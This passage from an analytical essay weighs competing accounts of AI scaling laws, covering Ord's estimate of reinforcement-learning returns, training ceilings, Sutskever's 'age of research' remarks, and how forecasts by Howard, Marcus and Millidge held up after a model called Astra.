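If we assume the curve starts at zero and has a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise Ord describes, from 20 to 80 percent over four tenfold increases in compute, gives a B of 0.30. Near the ceiling, the failure rate is then approximately (M/C)^0.30, a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining failures. Each halving adds fewer points to the score than the last, but it is still a substantial gain for someone who needs a long chain of correct steps. On this view, the curve for reinforcement learning is about as steep as those for pretraining, and the problem is mainly that developers have already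 made the gains that took little compute.

The important difference is the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method only made learning faster, while others changed the level at which it stopped. A model can level off well short of 100 percent, and more compute with the same method won't raise its score. The base model also matters. Llama 4 Scout reached a much higher ceiling than a model with 8 billion parameters, and it passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the compute. Ord's conversion treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as substitutes, so it leaves out the fact that larger pretrained models make reinforcement learning more productive.

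Ord's broader forecast has held up less well than his calculation, since the step from GPT-5 to Astra did not look like the end of progress from compute. The most likely reason he was wrong is that he assumed pretraining would stay stalled, and it resumed. Nesov had questioned that assumption before GPT-5 came out. He estimated that GPT-4.5 used only about three times the compute of some models people compared it with, whereas compute increases by a factor of 1,700 to 3,500 from GPT-4 to the training systems planned for 2028 to 2030. The models of 2026 don't show that reinforcement learning scales well by itself, and a developer with no new pretrained model might still reach the limit Ord described.

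### Does the argument from data carry over?

Millidge's explanation of scaling laws begins with a body of text whose patterns range from very strong to very weak. In reinforcement learning, a collection of tasks can play a similar role to the text. Suppose the problems in a test need anything from 1 to 10,000 units of training, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in training then solves another quarter of them, and the score, plotted on that scale, rises in a straight line like the ones OpenAI published. If all the problems needed about the same amount of training, the score would jump once and then stay flat.

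So a smooth curve can again come from structure outside the network. But people choose the tasks, and a fixed collection runs out of hard ones far sooner than the web runs out of weak patterns. Developers have to keep building harder tasks that someone can score, which is easy in mathematics and code but difficult for something like a legal strategy. The tasks a model can learn from also depend on what it can already do. The structure of the data is therefore a much less objective basis for a scaling law in reinforcement learning than in text prediction, and a forecast made on one collection of tasks may be of little use for another.

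### Sutskever's age of research

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research (The Decoder, 2025). He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. In his view, models need to learn far more efficiently, as people do. He said he had ideas about how to achieve this, but that it was no longer possible to discuss such things freely.

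Many readers took this to mean that progress was about to stop. Three days later Sutskever clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. This more modest claim is compatible with every scaling law holding exactly. Sutskever also has an interest in the matter, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less computing power than OpenAI or Google and is betting on new ideas.

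The phrase "age of research" was a misleading description of what developers would do next. Within a year OpenAI had carried out its largest training run, and the leading companies were multiplying their spending on compute. Companies could also combine scaling with research. Brockman credited GPT-5.5 to both new pretraining and two years of research, and Astra combined a larger run with a changed architecture. Testing such ideas also takes a great deal of compute, so a company that scales up can do more research.

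Sutskever's view that something is missing has held up better. Models still train on far more text than any person could read, and Epoch AI's test of models on its own work suggests that high scores overstate how dependable the models are. But he hasn't said what the missing ability is or how to measure it, so no new model can prove him wrong.

### Howard, Marcus and Millidge since then

Howard's forecast that the era of scaling was closing has not held up well. Astra's solutions to open mathematics problems also count against his view that models only interpolate, since nobody had written those solutions down before. Howard could answer that each solution recombines known methods, but then interpolation would be a much less serious limitation than it sounds.

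In a November 2025 essay, *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, Marcus treated Sutskever's interview as a belated admission of what Marcus had long argued. He mainly disputed the idea that scale alone would produce AGI. Astra doesn't settle that dispute, because OpenAI added reinforcement learning and a new design. Brockman said at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Epoch AI's results two months later are hard to reconcile with Brockman's claim under that definition, though they cover only one organisation's tasks.

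Millidge published his revised argument in August 2026, a few weeks before Astra. He would have expected that year's large runs, since he thought the curve would continue as long as developers could supply varied text. Liu and Gore would have expected them too, although they attribute the exponents to the network. Benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which account is right. For that, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to publish the losses of several models trained on the same text, along with the forecasts made before training.
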